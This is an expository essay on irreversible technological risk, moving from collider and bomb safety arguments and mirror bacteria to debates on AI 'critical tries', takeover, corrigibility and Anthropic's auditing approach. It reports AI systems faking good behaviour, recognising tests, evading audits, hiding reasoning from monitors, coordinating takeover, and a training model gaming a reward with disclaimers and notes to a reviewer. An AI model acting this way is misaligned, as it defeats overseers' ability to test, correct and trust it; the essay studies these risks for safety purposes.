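One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though a mistake can kill. Physicists who spend months checking a safety report should make fewer errors, but their error rate would have to be far lower to justify a figure of one in a billion.

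The least well-supported number in the example is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flaw only removes one reason for thinking disaster nearly impossible, and other reasons may remain. A reader who put this chance at one in 10 million would get a total very close to the report's original figure. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have little idea what value to use. The formula therefore can't settle how large a risk is, but it shows which judgement the answer depends on.

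This also suggests that analysts should look for independent arguments for safety. Suppose they find a second argument that also has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments will fail only once in a million cases, and the total risk drops to about two in a billion. As with duplicate channels, the gain is much smaller if the two share a weakness, such as reliance on the same physical theory.

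### The gap in a collider's safety report

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. In the late 1990s some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. One group calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year the collider ran, based on the number of stars that had evidently not been destroyed in this way.

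The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning about cosmic rays. Part of the reassurance came from the survival of the Earth and the Moon, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. They repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. From this they estimated a risk below one in a trillion a year.

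The experts who wrote the safety report had missed the gap, although it turned out not to matter. The rule that 3,000 trials without a failure show a failure rate below one in 1,000 is also weaker here, because it assumes that somebody would have been there to record a failure.

Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which some people feared would create black holes. They argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and the charged black holes that cosmic rays produce would already have destroyed the Earth. If that reasoning failed, black holes from cosmic rays would have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the ones before it are wrong, as in defence in depth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017)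 reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. There were then 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" found no argument for so low a value. This is probably too severe, since the LHC would be dangerous only if several separate pieces of physics were wrong in ways that happened to combine. But that reasoning concerns P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is where the paper said the safety case needed more work. A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ doesn't help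 estimate that chance, because it assumes the argument is sound.

### Two calculations by bomb designers

Physicists had to rely on a calculation of this kind during the Second World War. Edward Teller and others on the American bomb project asked whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. Their colleagues calculated that the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues again found that the reaction could not spread, but they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

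Bostrom calls this test the first existential risk that people created, although he accepts that ignition was physically impossible. His reason is that a decision has to rest on what people know at the time, and in 1945 the physicists could not be quite sure ignition was impossible. The objection that there was never any danger relies on facts they established only later and so could not act on.

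On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the general theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

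Some of the best physicists of their time made both calculations, and they knew the stakes were high. The ignition calculation was right, while the Bravo calculation was wrong by a factor of two to four, but the physicists survived and corrected their model. Two cases are far too few to give an error rate, but they make it difficult to believe that expert calculations about a new kind of explosion go wrong only once in a million attempts. They also show why the size of the margin matters, since a model that is wrong by a factor of four is harmless if the danger begins at a factor of 1,000.

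### Mirror bacteria

In those cases physicists could give strong reasons to think the feared reaction was impossible. Biologists now face a proposed technology for which nobody has found such a reason.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. As WHO explains, natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars are right-handed. A *mirror bacterium* would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that, according to some scientists, doing so is more than ten years away and would need a large investment. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which can last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make good drugs.

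In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Several researchers who had once hoped to make them now oppose doing so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the fear as disease in people, other animals and plants. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the bacteria might multiply even though most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, because they would have few natural predators. Somebody could also engineer them to digest ordinary nutrients.

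The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with engineered safeguards, ZME Science reports. Sealed rooms and filters depend on people who make mistakes, and ordinary pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. Biologists can also, for example, make the bacterium need a nutrient that doesn't exist outside the laboratory, but a mutation might remove that need. A 1,000-litre tank can hold about 10¹⁵ bacteria, so if the mutation occurred in one cell out of a trillion, about 1,000 of them would no longer depend on the nutrient.

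Biologists might be able to make escape by mutation extremely unlikely by adding a second dependency. If it failed as rarely as the first, and independently of it, the expected number of escaped cells would fall from 1,000 to about one billionth. They can't do the same for misuse, because anyone who had learned to build a mirror bacterium with two dependencies could probably build one without them. The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to stop before the first one exists, because the knowledge of how to build it would also be hard to take back.

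Several bodies have since taken a position:

- Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the scientists' analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. ECOticias reports this, and also that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, will not pay for work aimed at making mirror organisms.
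- WHO, in a document that ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) dates to 5 February 2026, explained how mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm.
- The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

These are findings, recommendations and funding policies, not laws. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, current governance is not equipped to prevent, detect or respond to mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, then moving towards regulation of the technologies that would make a mirror bacterium possible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also puts prevention first. It treats countermeasures and resilience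 as "constrained contingencies", so error-tolerant measures would be a limited fallback.

At the meetings that followed the warning, participants broadly agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous, and disagreed mostly about how to handle earlier stages of research. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people who discussed how safety rules could develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should ever do such work. At a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher worried that public accounts were going beyond the science, and argued for a few narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping framework. A narrow ban would let chemists keep making mirror drugs, but it would also let them keep developing some of the parts that a mirror bacterium needs.

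### Does the argument forbid too much?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against this kind of caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He said that people who must prove a thing harmless before trying it will try nothing new, and so will lose the safety that new things bring. Early anaesthetics killed some patients, for example, but surgery would be far more dangerous today if doctors had waited for one that never killed. Wildavsky thought societies become safer mainly by trying things, finding errors while they are small, and building up the wealth and knowledge to cope with surprises.

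His argument is sound for anaesthetics because other hospitals can learn from one hospital's fatal mistake. It can't justify a trial whose failure would leave no one to learn from it. But it is still a reason not to call every serious accident irretrievable, since people who do so will forbid trials that would have made them safer. The early arguments about reactors came close to making that mistake.

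Doing nothing has risks as well, and Häfele argued that a country can't judge the risk of reactors without also judging the risk of whatever it would use instead. He considered limiting radiation from nuclear plants to 5 millirem a year, about a twenty-fourth of the natural background. Critics of nuclear power estimated cancers from small doses by a method that would give about 120 cases a year if all 200 million Americans received this much radiation. The same kind of arithmetic gave about 60,000 American deaths a year from the sulphur dioxide in polluted air, much of which came from burning coal and oil. Neither figure is reliable, because both extrapolate from much higher doses.

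*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about AI and the loss of *Challenger*, similarly argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to compare doing nothing with the other options, using whatever rough probabilities experts can give them. Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irretrievable failure over a century, but reduces the chance of another such failure from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The total risk is 6 in 10,000 with the technology and 10 in 10,000 without it, so a ban would make people less safe. Mirror bacteria are an easier case because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, they appear to offer no substantial benefits to weigh against the danger.

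Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their formula would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They replied that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply gives less guidance when a mechanism is barely plausible, as it was for strangelets, and people then have to decide how low a risk must be to be acceptable.

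That limit can't be zero, since Häfele's reasoning rules out zero for any working machine. A *defended limit* therefore differs from error-proof design in the strict sense, which allows no residual error. To defend a limit, somebody must name a probability, explain why people should accept it, and give evidence that the real risk is lower.

How much risk to allow is partly a moral question. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* compares one chance in 1,000 that 1,000 people will die with one chance in 10 that 10 people will. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but there can be moral reasons to treat one as more serious. Expected deaths are an even less helpful guide when everyone might die. If the loss also includes people who would never be born, and there are a million times as many of them as there are people alive now, the allowed risk for the LHC falls from 15 in 100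 million to 15 in 100 trillion. No safety argument could show that the risk is that low, and even deciding not to run the LHC could not meet that limit.

Häfele preferred to compare a risk with existing natural risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or one in 10 million a century. By that standard, a limit of 1 per cent a century is 100,000 times too generous, but people might be able to show that they had met the 1 per cent limit. If reviewers can justify 99.9 per cent confidence in a safety argument covering the whole century, the possibility of a flaw in the argument adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, even if every flaw would lead to disaster. Ten technologies with arguments of that quality would use up the entire 1 per cent. If reviewers can justify only 99 per cent confidence, one technology would use it all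 up, unless they can also show that a flaw would probably be harmless.

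## Will advanced AI allow more than one try?

AI developers have learned mostly by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does, and retrain it when it does something they don't want. They want *alignment*, which means making a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Trial and error works as long as people can still correct a system that turns out badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a sufficiently capable AI could stop people from correcting it.

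### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out his case in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He starts from the premises that an intelligent system could in principle pursue almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. He concludes that an AI far more capable than people would probably get rid of them if it didn't care about them.

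A *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would be irreversible. Yudkowsky argues that the first comes when people run a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He expects that researchers with 100 years and unlimited attempts would work out how to give such a system the right aims. He would accept a powerful, useful AI that had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

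By the time of the first critical try, developers will have studied many weaker systems. The MIRI list gives several reasons why what they learn may not carry over:

- Developers can't train an AI by letting it do something lethal and then marking it down. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour lasts in dangerous ones.
- A more capable system has more options, so it may show faults that a weaker one never had the chance to show.
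- A system may behave well only to win its developers' trust. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence, which is Yudkowsky's guess for want of better information, half of the problems will first appear after it.

Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but researchers would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the later system. He also expects other developers to be able to build equally dangerous systems within a few years of the first, which may leave researchers little time.

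The possibility of deception weakens the statistics of testing. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than 0.03 per cent of the time. Suppose the system recognises 99 per cent of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 tests say anything about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the limit rises to

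3/100 = 3 per cent.

If an AI system recognises every test, passing those tests isn't evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Boeing's engineers never had this problem, because an aircraft fuselage can't recognise a test.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He used three historical failures to show how a project can still have only one try even when its designers have prepared well.

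Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so NASA had designed it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The antenna turned away, and the lander could receive no more updates. Engineers tried to work out where it was pointing but never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link reduced the problem of distance without removing it, because any fault in the link itself left the engineers as helpless as if they had no link. The link was still worth having, and the lander had already worked for six years.

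Mars Observer shows the limits of testing. NASA launched the probe in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight and collected in the pipes, then exploded when controllers brought the engine back into use. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

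The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929, based on the lessons of the First World War. Yudkowsky says French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly under air cover, and France fell within weeks. The French had learned a great deal from the previous war, but some of it was wrong for this one. Yudkowsky also mentions that they had disregarded war games suggesting that the Germans might come through the Ardennes, so, as with Aloha 243, somebody had evidence of the danger before the failure.

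Yudkowsky chose these cases because they failed, so they aren't evidence of how often first attempts fail. But they do show that a means of recovery, careful testing and past experience can each be inadequate. People would rely on all three with advanced AI. As a means of recovery, retraining an AI is rather like sending Viking an update, because it works only if the system still accepts the correction.

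### What he does not claim

Researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, according to the MIRI list, but Yudkowsky argues that what they learn may not be enough once a system could win if it turned on people. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars, which tells you little about whether to trust them with a billion, because they can see that the billion is worth stealing.

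He also rejects the reply that AI will develop gradually and give developers many chances to correct mistakes. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, he says, but its founders usually get only one chance to succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, a French soldier could lose a skirmish without France losing the war, but France could lose the war only once.

Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even an easy problem can be dangerous under these conditions. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had said he doesn't expect developers to fail if they need only train away faults that are easy to detect. Dickens points to the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle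 without brakes, which he allegedly drove into a wall. In 70 years of building steam pumps, no one had learned to fit brakes, because pumps don't need them.

Dickens guesses that people would face a 10 per cent chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment were easy and the methods developed on weaker systems worked on stronger ones. Vasco Grilo replied that there is less than a 0.001 per cent chance of something like an all-powerful civilisation with alien values suddenly appearing in the next ten years. Neither calculated his figure. They disagree mainly about whether AI will develop gradually under human influence, as earlier technologies did, or become so independent that this history is a poor guide.

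### When is a critical try alarming?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the phrase itself in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that every existential risk, by definition, involves a critical try. This is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

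Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, usually by practising on similar but less dangerous tasks. So the worrying claim about AI is that such practice won't teach people enough, which is separate from the claim that the final attempt allows no retry. AI systems also might not naturally develop a wish to deceive their developers. Developers could then succeed without having found a way to prevent such a wish, although they would have taken a serious gamble if they couldn't tell beforehand.

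He then asks when a critical try would occur. He defines it by a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability of one or more AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before that point, people can rely on an AI's inability to win, and afterwards they have to rely on its choosing not to. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Can people avoid giving AI this advantage? |
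|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs try together | Perhaps, by relying less on AIs to restrain each other and by preventing them from coordinating, but it is harder |
| Short-term correlated | Several AIs seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
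| Long-term correlated | Several AIs seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI ever has a unilateral advantage. They could do this by spreading power widely and strengthening defences such as computer security. But the best defence against a superintelligent hacker might be another superintelligent AI, so the defending AIs could come to hold most of the power. If AI development doesn't slow down, he expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by working together.

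In engineering terms, the defending AIs are redundant safeguards, and coordination among them would be a common-cause failure. Carlsmith suggests that they might also fail together if a war or natural disaster gave many AIs a reason to seek power at once, or if one AI's attempt prompted others to join.

The time people need to respond matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 12 AI systems a year escape human control, at random times and independently, and people can cope with two at once but not three. If containing each one takes a week, three or more escapes in the same week would overwhelm them, and the chance of that in any given week is about 1 in 580. If containment takes six months, the chance of three or more escapes in a given six-month period is about 94 per cent. A war that caused several escapes in one week could overwhelm people even if they needed only a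 week to contain each system.

Carlsmith notes that the advantage may not arrive at a definite moment. An AI might have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if it tried, and its successor 10 per cent, so people might not know which try was the first critical one. A commenter on his essay objected that people could also lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage, for example by starting a process they couldn't or wouldn't stop. This could happen if companies came to depend on AI for research and no longer understood the results.

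### The case for learning as we go

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that an AI catastrophe might look like an abrupt coup. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from the first claim to a different one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

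Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal beforehand. He thinks they can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for how well they should be able to interpret an AI's internal workings, and study deception before an AI is good at it. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made the same point about deception in 2022. While an AI is still bad at deceiving people, researchers can find out how deception begins and test remedies.

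Christiano also doubts that developers will face a single leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He argues that they can keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, and that a system that hid its abilities during training would lose out to systems that showed them. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that if such a plan goes wrong, people still don't get another try.

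Christiano sees a serious danger in relying on experience. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists. The MD-11 supports his distinction, since engineers had a redesigned bearing by 2008 but airlines could keep installing the old one.

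The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of Yudkowsky's premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and they argue that an AI's power depends largely on what people allow it to do. They would therefore rather build resilience than keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure.

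This resembles Wildavsky's case for trial and error and has the same limit, because a society can recover from a failure only if some people survive it. But some measures that build resilience would also make an irretrievable failure less likely. Better-defended computers, for example, would make it harder for one AI to gain the unilateral advantage that Carlsmith wants to prevent.

### How much of the learning carries over?

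Several commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay thought it did not address the main disagreement. Nearly all of them accepted that there would be at least one critical try, but they differed over how much developers could learn from weaker systems. One commenter objected that the essay's arguments could not determine how much.

Marks restated his position in the discussion. He expects some risk of catastrophe at each new level of AI capability, but he thinks work on systems at the level below can substantially reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones in the ways that matter. He thinks Yudkowsky points out ways this work can fail but seldom addresses the most plausible reasons to expect it to succeed.

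Yudkowsky argues that the change from a laboratory AI to a superintelligence would be much greater than the change from a test chamber to space, and that NASA understood conditions in space far better than developers understand what happens inside an AI. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but the number of differences matters less than whether any one of them defeats a safeguard. Mars Observer worked in space for 11 months, and investigators blamed its loss on one slow leak.

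Another commenter asked whether calling AI a one-shot problem adds anything to saying that it could cause extinction, since extinction is always irreversible. People who replied suggested that "first" is a matter of degree, and that a try counts as more of a first try the less it resembles earlier ones. Deflecting a large asteroid would be less of a first try, for example, because people could practise on small ones and the same physics would apply. A critical try is most dangerous when it also differs greatly from anything people have done before.

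Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, wrote that realistic tests can give developers relevant experience before a critical try, and that monitoring and extra layers of protection can make the try less critical. He still estimates an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure on current plans, because he expects several critical tries during rapid AI development and thinks competition will leave companies little time to prepare for them.

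Taking small steps doesn't guarantee useful practice. One commenter imagined someone who fears that a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere, and so first tests one with a tenth of the yield, then a fifth. Each success shows only that the smaller bomb was safe. The engineers at EBR-II also worked up in steps, but they had a theory to test at each step. Alignment researchers can work in steps too, but they have no comparable theory of how an AI's aims will change as it becomes more capable.

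Cubesats, which are very small satellites built from standard parts, offer some evidence that practice reduces failures. A former aerospace engineer in the discussion reported that until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact or failed within days, but that this later fell to around 20 per cent. He attributed the improvement mostly to companies that launched many copies of one design and to universities that could buy parts with a record of earlier flights. People improved first attempts by making them less novel, much as Boeing did with successive airliners. AI developers, by contrast, often combine several changes in a new model after only basic tests of each, according to Kokotajlo.

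### A single contest can still be won

A commenter on *Irretrievability* used the example of the Maginot Line to argue that having one chance doesn't by itself make failure likely. The line was a single try for France and it failed, but Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a single try, and it worked. In a war, a side needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent.

Another commenter added that a single contest gives the weaker side a better chance than a series does. If a team has a 30 per cent chance of winning one game, it has only about a 16 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five series. People facing a more capable AI might therefore prefer one contest to many. But an engineer who can fail and try again does much better than either team. With five independent attempts that each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success is

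1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

Yudkowsky's point is that people would lose this second kind of retry.

An AI that wanted to take over might also have only one chance. If people caught it, they could shut it down and examine it, as happens in AI 2027, a fictional scenario that one commenter cited. This gives people an advantage while their defences are strong, but a weaker one if the AI can wait until it is confident of winning, or if developers catch it and carry on regardless. In a discussion of whether researchers might detect a plot by examining an AI's internal workings, one participant predicted that developers would carry on, because a company that stopped would fear losing to its competitors.

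### Do small errors grow or shrink?

If developers get only one try, it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct result is good enough. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that it may not be, because people value many things and leaving out just one could ruin the result. In his example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever.

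Christiano's answer is to aim for a *corrigible* AI, one that is willing to let people correct it, rather than an AI with a complete set of human values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning that an AI generally prefers to build other AIs that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of human values, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible AI, he argues, prefers to build AIs that share its overseer's preferences, even where its own differ. Each generation might then move closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI could start from many imperfect positions and still move towards an acceptable one, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

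Christiano also expects distorted values to persist, which is partly why he prefers to aim for corrigibility. The two views differ on whether corrigibility is itself fragile.

Suppose each AI trains its successor, multiplies any existing error in its willingness to be corrected by *r*, and adds a new error *c*. The error *e* in each generation then follows

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *re*ₙ + *c*.

If the initial error is 1 per cent, and each generation multiplies the error it inherits by *r* and adds a new error *c* of 1 per cent, the error after ten generations is about 5 per cent when *r* is 0.8, 11 per cent when *r* is 1, and 32 per cent when *r* is 1.2. When *r* is below 1, the error never exceeds *c*/(1 − *r*), which is 5 per cent for an *r* of 0.8. Christiano's basin requires *r* to stay below 1, and developers could then tolerate small mistakes. When *r* is above 1, even a very small initial error eventually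 becomes large.

Real corrigibility is unlikely to reduce to one number, and *r* might change as AI becomes more capable. A basin also has an edge, past which the system can no longer be corrected. Viking 1 was corrigible in the simple sense that it accepted whatever software the engineers sent, and for years they could fix one update's faults with another. The update of November 1982 took it past the edge in a single step. An AI might similarly accept one well-meant change that made it reject all later ones. A wide basin reduces this danger, but developers would still need to know roughly where the edge was.

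Christiano supports his optimism with an analogy from animal breeding. He thinks that if people had been bred for friendliness and willingness to be corrected, they would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability. He thinks breeding might keep working until its subjects were far beyond that range, if the cleverest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully. Breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is, because breeders and developers both choose what they want. But breeders select for what they can see, and a clever enough animal that wanted to stay in the programme could pretend to be friendly.

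### What would show who is right?

Researchers could test the basin directly by giving a model a small, known resistance to correction, having it help train a successor, and repeating this for several generations. If the resistance shrank each time, even as the models became more capable, that would favour Christiano, but if it grew, or returned after training had apparently removed it, that would favour Yudkowsky. The researchers would need a measure of resistance that did not rely only on how the model behaved when it knew they were watching.

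They could also test how well lessons carry over from one model to the next by predicting, before training each new model, which alignment methods would still work and which new faults it would have. If the predictions stayed accurate through several large increases in capability, that would support Marks and Christiano. Frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky, but finding them early enough would also let people correct the problems, which could make the outcome he fears less likely.

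Repeated failures in weak systems would count clearly against the optimists' view, but repeated successes would count less against Yudkowsky's, because he expects some of the worst faults to appear only when an AI could win against humans. In an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, he worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before it became critical. Successes would count for more if researchers could also explain why a method worked and predict where it would stop working.

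## Can the failures of AI systems be bounded in practice?

AI companies are building more capable systems without waiting for researchers to settle that disagreement, so they need ways to limit the harm when a system misbehaves. They could borrow the methods engineers in other fields use for machines that must not fail, or accept that training will go wrong and try to detect the resulting problems early.

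### What reliable engineering needs

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, favours borrowing safety practices from other fields. In 2021 he called rejecting them one of the dumbest mistakes that clever people had ever made. A year later he suggested writing hundreds of pages on how an AI should behave in each application and how much error to accept.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His former colleagues built part of the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't rehearse there, but their equipment worked the first time. Byrnes thinks engineers can manage this only when they have several things:

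- They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
- They know the conditions it will meet, such as heat, vibration and radiation.
- They have a model that predicts the performance of the whole device from the behaviour of its parts, including parts that fail.
- They run tests that produce many measurements, not just a pass or a fail, and compare these with the model's predictions. A mismatch may reveal something they had overlooked.

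A general AI that founded and ran a company would have no precise specification to meet. An engineer can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds within a certain error, but nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for running a cloud-computing business in 1994, because the business didn't exist yet. The AI would also help to change the world it worked in, and researchers have no theory that predicts its decisions from its parts.

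Byrnes still thinks developers need the equivalent of these practices, because he sees no other way to make something work on the first attempt in a new setting. He suggests the specification would have to describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, and says he doesn't know how to write such a specification.

Some commenters defended more modest goals. One proposed making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99 per cent of the time, just as engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this to guaranteeing a car only for driving on a dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car may be very reliable there and still fail on a cold, wet road.

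Another commenter drew on Leveson's methods and argued that engineers need to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, they keep it indoors during thunderstorms. Byrnes had anticipated a similar proposal. He expects a clever AI to find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, however long. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, a single rule against doing bad things would work just as well.

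His reply is convincing for rules that the AI has to interpret. It is weaker for limits that people impose from outside, because a computer with no network connection can't send a message, however the AI interprets the rules. A narrow guarantee can therefore help if people can enforce it without the AI's co-operation.

### Bumpers

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubts that developers will gain the understanding Byrnes wants before they need it. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, he proposes relying on trial and error instead. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. The process has four steps:

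1. Developers train a model and try to make it helpful, honest and harmless.
2. At several points they audit it in many ways at once, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
4. When the warning signs stop, they release the model but keep monitoring it, and go back to step 3 if they find another.

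Bowman thinks that no single check is dependable, but that half a dozen good ones would probably catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability. Using several checks is error-tolerant design, because developers expect mistakes and don't need to know in advance what they will be.

Anthropic has since used the third step. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. The mistake wasted time and computing power but harmed nobody.

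Bowman admits that repeatedly rejecting models that fail audits can make the audits less reliable, because it favours models that pass, including any that do so by evading the audits. He thinks developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times if their audits are excellent and varied, but a handful of repetitions could be too many if they have only two or three audits.

The danger also depends on how often training produces a bad model in the first place. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts do, the audits miss a tenth of the bad models, and every good model passes. The chance that a model is bad although it passed is

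0.2 × 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

If 90 per cent of attempts produce a bad model, the chance that the model that passes is bad rises to about 47 per cent. A long run of failed audits should therefore make developers less confident in the model that finally passes, since it suggests that good models are rare. The chance also rises if developers' changes hide the symptoms without removing the cause. If 20 per cent of attempts are bad but the audits now miss half of them, it is about 11 per cent.

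Developers can also weaken a check by accident. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly trained models on this reasoning in some runs. The company tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

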